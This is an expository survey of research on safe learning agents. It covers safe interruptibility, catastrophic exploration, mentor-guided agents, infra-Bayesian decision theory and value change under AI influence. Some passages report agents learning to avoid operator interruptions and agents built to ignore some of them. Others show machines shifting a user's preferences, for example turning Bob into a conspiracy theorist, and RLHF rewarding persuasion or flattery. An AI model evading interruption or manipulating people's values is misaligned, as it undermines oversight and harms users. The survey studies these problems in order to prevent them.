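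### Interruptions that must sometimes fail

A well-known result about shutdown also involves endless exploration. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep a learning agent from treating interruptions as part of its task. In one of their examples, two courses of action have discounted values of 2 and 1.8, but operators interrupt only the better one. If they interrupt it at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task then switches to the worse course to avoid them.

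Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning, a standard method, has this property under certain conditions. It estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will choose the best action at every later step, so forcing the agent to do something else does not lower the estimate. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, forced or not, so it needs a modification to be safely interruptible.

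The proof needs exploration at the point where the estimates converge. They do so only if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, and an operator who always succeeded in interrupting the agent in some state would prevent that. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions. In one version, on the nth visit to a state, the agent ignores an interruption with probability c′/√n, and an agent that is free to act explores with probability c/√n. If there are m actions, the chance of taking any particular one is at least

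(c/√n) × (c′/√n) × (1/m) = cc′/(mn).

The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent takes each action infinitely often.

If c′ is 1 and the operator tries to interrupt the agent on every visit, the agent will have ignored about 200 interruptions by the 10,000th visit. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an interruption could, for example, stop a robot on the verge of a cliff. Their proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it can recover from any fall. For more general environments they use asymptotic optimality, which the agent can satisfy even if it falls and cannot recover.

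### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens to an agent that explores this much in a dangerous world. They assumed the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1.

They first prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable plan forever, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent carries out some plan in such a situation a few times and then never again. Some other computable environment is identical to the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations fit both environments, and its guarantee covers both. But in the second one it keeps passing up a value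 of 1 for something clearly lower, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

Suppose some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent whenever a certain situation arises, and the situation keeps arising. The agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could not possibly destroy itself would have lost much of its ability. This interpretation is not part of the proof, and they acknowledge that it would not fit a chess program. The theorem applies to any event, including accidents that harm people but leave the agent intact.

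The agent has to take such risks because it cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The kind of broad prior that Russell recommended includes absurd hypotheses, and an agent that must be optimal under all of them has to test them. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test that hypothesis too.

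A Bayesian agent that only maximises expected reward can stop exploring even with the same broad prior. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of ½. Another action either gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, or gives 0 forever. The prior probability that it gives 0 forever is ½. An early test is worthwhile, but after a failed test at step 100, that probability rises to about 99%. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action's ½, so the agent stops testing.

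Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given the danger of exploring, but it may mean that the agent never converges on the best behaviour. Leike and colleagues cite a proof that a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent on almost any poor policy, as long as the policy yields some reward.

### Letting a mentor explore

A machine can avoid this dilemma if someone else knows which actions are safe. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It sometimes lets a mentor (a trusted person or policy) choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from the result. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward.

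Mentee's list of hypotheses must include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its prior must have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. The probability of asking the mentor therefore goes to zero. By then Mentee correctly predicts the results of following the mentor and, by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, the results of its own policy. If its own policy were worse than the mentor's, it would predict this and switch. Its value is therefore eventually at least as high as the mentor's from the same position. Mentee doesn't need accurate beliefs about actions that neither of them takes.

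In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help in about 7% of steps. However, only its exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

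Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) closes this gap in a simpler world, with finitely many fully observed states and finitely many hypotheses. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. The mentor must never do anything unsafe and must have some chance of choosing the best action. The agent can eventually do as well as the best policy, even if the mentor rarely chooses the best action. If the mentor chooses it 1% of the time, the agent sees it after about 100 requests on average. This method does not work in a world where no situation occurs twice.

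Cohen and Hutter took another approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent judges each plan by the worst case over a set of plausible world models, and it can ask a mentor what to do. In the lever example, pulling the lever could lose everything, so the agent leaves it alone. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. This result requires the true model to stay in the set. The guardrails of 2024 use similar bounds on the true model's posterior probability. The agent also asks the mentor for help less and less often, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

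### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

These methods, apart from Kosoy's, maintain a posterior over a vast range of environments, which no real computer could do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a guarantee that does not need Bayesian inference. In each of T rounds their agent sees an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

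μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T),

which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Multiplying the payoffs across rounds is a much stricter test than averaging them. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per round has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is only about 0.005%. The agent also never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

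To learn anything about inputs that it has not asked about, the agent needs some connection between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar one:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where π is the mentor's policy, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is a constant.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one. Their proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections and randomly chooses which action is safe in each, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. The wrong action is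 only slightly risky, because local generalization limits how fast the risk can rise within a section.

Suppose there are 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, and that L is 1. The agent has no information about at least 99% of the sections and chooses wrongly in about half of them. That makes roughly 50 million mistakes, each with an average risk of 1 in 4 million. The expected number of catastrophes is about 12, so the agent's chance of avoiding them all is about 4 in a million.

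Assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and can learn avoids the impossibility result. One measure of learnability is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible assignment of two actions. The policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes a car brake for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of sections increases.

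A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, since even threshold functions have infinite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answers. In each round, it picks a candidate policy according to these weights. If the mentor has already chosen the action this policy proposes for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it queries the mentor.

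Learning the policy keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. For one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds allow about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1%. They also allow questions in 10% of rounds. For a trillion rounds, the total risk falls to 0.01% and the share of rounds with questions to 1%. Both regret and the query rate approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

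Local generalization is still necessary even when learnability holds. Without local generalization, a single mistake could make catastrophe certain, and Plaut and colleagues show that no agent can avoid all mistakes while rarely asking for help, even if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated.

### Mistakes with lasting consequences

In this model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where its actions determine which states it meets later. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then takes their own actions. If the mentor reaches "heaven" while the agent ends up in "hell", the agent's regret grows in every later round, unlike the gap measured by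 asymptotic optimality.

The proof treats any departure from the mentor's future as a catastrophe. A departure can lose at most 1 unit of reward per round, or T over all T rounds. If the total chance of departing goes to zero as T grows, so does the average regret per round. The query rate also goes to zero. The argument requires local generalization to hold for the way actions change the state, meaning that taking the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to almost the same distribution of next states.

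| Agent | What the world must be like | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Always safe, sometimes optimal | The best policy's average reward |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Computable and on the agent's list | Has a policy on the agent's list | At least the mentor's value from the agent's current position |
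| Cohen and Hutter's | Described by a model that stays in the pessimistic set | Sets acceptable precedents | No unprecedented events, with high probability |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Similar inputs carry similar risks | Fixed policy from a learnable class | Almost the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Actions have similar effects in similar states | Fixed policy from a learnable class | Almost the mentor's average reward from the start |

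### If novelty never runs out

In each of these proofs, the agent can stop asking for help because the amount of novelty is limited. Kosoy's agent can encounter only finitely many states, and Mentee's prior contains a finite amount of information. Plaut and colleagues' agents can encounter infinitely many states, but for almost every new state, they eventually have an answer from a similar earlier one.

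How long this takes depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. In the 2025 result, the bound on the query rate shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, that gives:

| Dimensions | Query rate over a million rounds | Query rate over a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples in advance so that it does not have to cover the whole space by asking. They concede that their rates are "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

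The bound also assumes that the range of states does not grow much. In ten dimensions, it guarantees a vanishing query rate only if the greatest distance between states grows more slowly than the 110th root of the number of rounds, which is about 1.3 after a trillion rounds.

If the agent keeps meeting unfamiliar states at a steady rate, it has to keep asking at that rate. For example, if 2% of its decisions involve a state that is not close to any earlier one, it will ask about at least 2% of its decisions forever. At a million decisions a day, that is at least 20,000 questions a day. A designer could reduce this number by letting the agent rely on less similar precedents, but each mistake could then be more dangerous.

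The agent must also recognize unfamiliar states. To do this, the algorithm needs exact distances between states, which must be described so that similar states carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### If the mentor is wrong

Suppose that a mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision. Over a million decisions, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.005%. An agent certain to cause a catastrophe then has a regret of only 0.005%, so low regret is almost no evidence of safety. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

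Occasional errors also break the assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy from the known class. Suppose an inattentive mentor shows the agent a dangerous action. The algorithm records it as a precedent, so the same action passes the similarity check for every nearby state. The agent never observes payoffs and may not ask about those states again. Kosoy's agent has a similar weakness, because a single unsafe demonstration is enough to permit the action in that state.

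Asking a mentor what to do has an advantage over asking for approval, as an agent does in the off-switch game. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person might approve a dangerous plan because it is too complicated for them to recognize the danger. The same person would probably never carry out such a plan, because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

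## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world, from 2020

Mentee, the agent that lets a mentor explore for it, has a guarantee only if the true environment is on its list of hypotheses. A machine in the real world cannot have such a list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand. Because she is smaller than that world, she has no room for an accurate, detailed model of it.

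### Why the truth is missing from the list

A machine with 10 bits of memory cannot record the state of a world whose other parts hold 20 bits, because its memory has only 1,024 possible states and the rest of the world has about a million. A complete model would also have to describe the machine's own memory, which would use up all 10 bits. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalises this situation by treating the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its programs.

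Compression is of limited help. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, which could have a short description. But the agent could work out only roughly what they imply, and a Bayesian cannot use a hypothesis without calculating its predictions.

An agent's hypotheses can also leave out the true environment when that environment contains other agents. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a Bayesian agent, considers every computable environment but is not computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore does not consider any environment containing a second AIXI, so the usual proofs do not apply there.

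Less powerful learners have the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Doing well against every strategy in the class may require a strategy outside it. If Bob uses one, Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out. Demski and Garrabrant describe a solution for agents with unlimited computing power, but Kosoy and Pathak regard the general problem as open.

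Some guarantees hold without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant note that log(1/w), the earlier limit on forecasting errors, still limits how much worse a Bayesian predicts than any hypothesis with prior weight w, true or not. This guarantees little if every hypothesis predicts badly. It also covers only predictions, and the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

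In August 2020, Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier developed delegative reinforcement learning, proposed a different kind of hypothesis in an approach they called *infra-Bayesianism*. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that an agent that cannot learn its whole environment may still learn some property of it. For example, it might learn that every other bit in a long sequence is 0, even if the rest come from a process too complex for it to model.

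The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions with this property. Such a set, called a *credal set*, must be closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members. It judges each policy by the lowest expected value that any member gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst member.

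In Berk's fair coin example, a Bayesian who considered only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads became nearly certain of one of them. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold the single hypothesis that the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, which is true. If this agent is offered a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads, it refuses, because the bet's expected value in the worst case is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. A Bayesian who is sure of 3/4 would pay 0.7 for the same bet and lose 0.2 per toss on average.

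The agent's caution also has a price, since a bet on a fair coin at 0.4 gains 0.1 per toss. How much the agent gives up depends on the width of the set:

| Hypothesis about the probability of heads | Highest acceptable price | Average result per toss at a price of 0.4 | Average result per toss at a price of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3/4 (false) | 0.75 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.1 | 0 |
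| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A narrow set is more useful than a wide one, provided that it is true.

### Updating on an observation

Worst-case reasoning makes it harder to learn from observations. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, and the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

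| Policy | Average in the first environment | Average in the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent simply discards the possibility of tails, each answer scores 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it must remember how much tails would have contributed to the plan's average score, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. An infra-Bayesian update therefore attaches the corresponding value to each distribution. If every set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

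### What the regret bounds promise

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for agents with such hypotheses in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. A model M gives a credal set M(a) for each action a. In every round the agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution from M(a), and the agent sees an observation o and earns r(a, o). Nature may choose differently each time and may respond to everything the agent has done. M is true if nature always stays within its sets. The regret after T rounds is

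T · maxₐ min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[r(a, o)] − expected total reward.

The benchmark is what someone could guarantee if they knew the true model but not nature's choices. Work on adversarial environments usually compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid the hindsight benchmark because, for some problems of this kind, regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

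More than one model can be true. For a fair coin, it is true that the probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4, and also that it is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the bet costs 0.4, the best guaranteed average payoff per toss is 0 under the first model, from refusing, and 0.05 under the second, from buying. An agent that has both models on its list and low regret against every true model must therefore earn at least about 0.05 per toss in the long run. If its list held only the wider range, it could refuse forever and have no regret, while giving up an average of 0.1 per toss. The agent's behaviour converges on the standard set by its best true hypothesis, which may be well below the best behaviour in the actual world.

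Appel and Kosoy proved that regret can be limited to roughly √T growth for a class of linear bandits and for episodic reinforcement learning. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the reinforcement learning bound is H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one.

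The agent makes forecasts by running a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor that reliably profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the model's sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can profit forever. The forecasts must therefore come to satisfy every true model. With a million models and a permitted failure probability of 1%, the total forecasting error against a true model stays below ln(2 × 10⁸), or about 19, however long the agent runs.

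A forecast can fit a true model and still be wrong. If the model states that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the model but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the forecast reward exceeds the actual reward.

This approach still assumes realizability, as Kosoy and Pathak make explicit, because one of the hypotheses must be true. The assumption is weaker, though, because that hypothesis has to be true only of the things it constrains. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car, whose model can partly predict traffic from physical laws and common driving habits while leaving the peculiarities of individual drivers open. A designer could make realizability certain by adding the hypothesis that anything can happen, but this would guarantee almost nothing. A useful guarantee therefore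 requires some hypothesis on the list to be both true and informative enough to act on.

### Optimism about the rules

These learners are less cautious than their worst-case rule suggests. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm begins by assuming that nature has very little freedom, and picks the arm with the best worst case under that assumption. It plays the arm repeatedly and compares the average outcome with its guess. If they don't match, it assumes nature has more freedom and chooses again. The algorithm plans for the worst that nature can do within the assumed limits, but it starts with optimistic limits, so it tries an arm because the arm might turn out to be good.

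This works because the rules stay the same in every round, so no mistake lowers what the agent can guarantee afterwards. Each of Appel and Kosoy's episodes also starts afresh. The proofs therefore exclude traps. An agent equally optimistic about the lever described earlier would pull it.

The algorithm handles observational equivalence better. If nature never makes some of the choices the rules allow, the learner cannot discover that those choices are allowed. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this does no harm, because the learner needs to know only about the outcomes that nature produces. The learner's regret can therefore stay low even if its beliefs about the rules never converge on the truth.

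### Experiments with two actions

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). They tested it on very small problems, with two actions and no states that change over time. As a check, they gave the agent ordinary probabilities in four standard two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

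In the next test, arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, so past results could not be used to predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, this is 0.3 less than the other arm would give, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at one end of its range. One that always chooses arm 1 can fall short by 0.5 per step. This is a weak baseline, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

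They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses whether the agent will take one box or two. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and a transparent box always holds $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

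The most informative test was a bandit problem with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to these two possibilities.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
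|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe and therefore an average loss of 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once. The Bayesian agent with the bad prior seems to have pulled it until the first catastrophe, which has a 63% chance of happening within 100 pulls. Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling also had this problem.

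Aryal and colleagues call the bad prior misspecified, but the risky world was on that agent's list with a probability of 1%. Realizability held, and the agent's beliefs could converge, but they did so too late. The experiment therefore tests caution under a badly chosen prior, not the case that motivated infra-Bayesianism, in which the true world is missing from the list. A modest change to the prior would also have helped. Once a Bayesian knows which arm pays more, it avoids that arm if it gives the risky world a probability q above 4%, because 0.7 − 10q is then less than 0.3.

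In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm about 99 times in 100, so it got almost no evidence that the better arm was safe. Its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The median doesn't reflect the Bayesian agent's rare catastrophes, but even with those included, its average regret would be only about 7.

This agent learned less than Kosoy and Pathak's because it assumed the worst about whether its world was safe or risky, as well as about events within that world. A designer has to decide which uncertainties the agent should treat this way. The agent can resolve the others by trial and error, but that carries risks. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time, and that larger hypothesis classes and continuous states remain open problems.

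### The cost of computing the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that lack the computing power to model their world, so it is of limited use if it needs enormous computing power itself. In 2023 David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might help lead to better ones. The 2025 bounds are much stronger, but Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning algorithm is not computationally efficient.

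Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case, in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball and the rewards and constraints are linear. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds, T, and its regret grows roughly like √T, which is the best possible rate.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for a huge range of problems that have none known. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is a serious restriction, since finite lists of outcomes are common. In these cases, finding the action with the best worst case is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which that step is easy but learning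 is still hard.

### When every partial hypothesis fails

A guarantee based on a credal set can hold under some kinds of change. If the hypothesis is that the coin's probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4, the guarantee holds even if the probability keeps changing within that range forever, including in response to the agent's bets. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes a fixed probability has no such guarantee when the probability changes.

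The regret bound applies only if some hypothesis on the list is true. Suppose an agent has learned to rely on "between 0.45 and 0.55" and buys the bet at 0.4. If the probability of heads falls to 0.1, every hypothesis on the list is false, so the agent loses 0.3 per toss on average and the bound no longer protects it. In this example, counting heads would expose the problem, because even at a constant probability of 1/4, the lowest that the wider hypothesis allows, 100 tosses would produce 10 or fewer heads only about once in 7,000 attempts.

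Such a check needs data from the new situation, which may come too late. A car's model might constrain stopping distances but not other drivers' behaviour. Even if it is correct on every dry road, the first evidence against it could be a collision on ice. Adding "anything can happen" as a fallback would lead a gambler to refuse the bet, but a car in traffic has no equivalent option, because braking can also cause a crash.

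### Learning what people want

The regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy, and of Kosoy and Pathak, assume that the agent knows the reward function. They show that an agent can learn enough about how the world responds to its actions, but not that it can learn what people value.

Leaving human values open as well would not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour is compatible with both their real values and the exact opposite. If both are in the agent's credal set, an action worth 10 to the person has a worst case of −10, while doing nothing has a worst case of 0, so the agent would never help. To exclude the opposite values, a designer would need the same normative assumptions about people as before.

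Work on this question consists mostly of proposals. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a 2022 summary of PreDCA, an alignment proposal by Kosoy, and a 2023 post on whether infra-Bayesianism applies to value learning. In one extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent reasons about itself as part of the physical world. In the original version of this extension, the agent can act only as if no event had negative value, which conflicts with the ordinary view that creating suffering is bad. The index also lists a 2025 post on a version without this restriction.

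## Preferences that keep changing and people who adapt to the machine, from 2024

The methods described so far for learning human values treat those values as fixed. But people's tastes and convictions change, and a machine that interacts with someone every day can change them further. There may then be no single set of values for the machine's beliefs to converge on.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Even with exact information about what she wanted then and what she wants now, the assistant may be unable to determine which preference to follow.

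### Rewards that the machine can influence

Carroll and colleagues model such cases by giving a person several possible *cognitive states*, written θ. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. The machine's action a affects both the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next cognitive state, θ′, with probabilities

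T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a machine can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Bob values the two actions as follows:

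| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and each step takes a day. The totals for ten days depend on which Bob does the judging:

| Who judges | Leave him alone every day | Show conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
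| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A machine that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist. This loses 100 on the first day, but within three days total satisfaction is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person would have a higher average reward in the long run, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

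Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A recommender system that considers only the next click may serve clickbait, because it does not account for users later losing trust in its recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the reward functions and how they change can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical.

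In both examples, the machine has nothing left to learn because it has complete information about the reward functions the person could have and how its actions would change them. Even complete convergence of its beliefs would therefore not determine what it should do.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which reward functions count. They tested the rules on the cases of Bob and Diana and on several others, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In this example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. If his AI assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate it.

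| Rule | What the machine aims for | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfy the person at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Satisfy the person as they are at the end | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Satisfy the person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
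| Natural shifts | Satisfy the person they would have been without the machine | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy the person at each moment without changing how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Satisfy the person at the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Satisfy one reward function chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
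| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as inaction by every reward function, and leave no improvement that all would accept | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Initial reward works out well for Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, the machine will keep him that way, and will change him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Having the machine relearn his preferences at intervals might not help, since by then he would want to stay a conspiracy theorist.

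Existing systems resemble several of these rules. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge a response after it may have persuaded or flattered them. A company that learned a user's preferences once and then trained a system on them would be using something like initial reward.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm to both Bob and Derek, but only by doing nothing, which also leaves Diana on her sofa. ParetoUD can permit influence that is good under all of a person's possible reward functions, as good teaching might be. When those functions conflict sharply, it may allow only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule avoids this trade-off, though they point out that people often help friends who are changing, in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do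 it.

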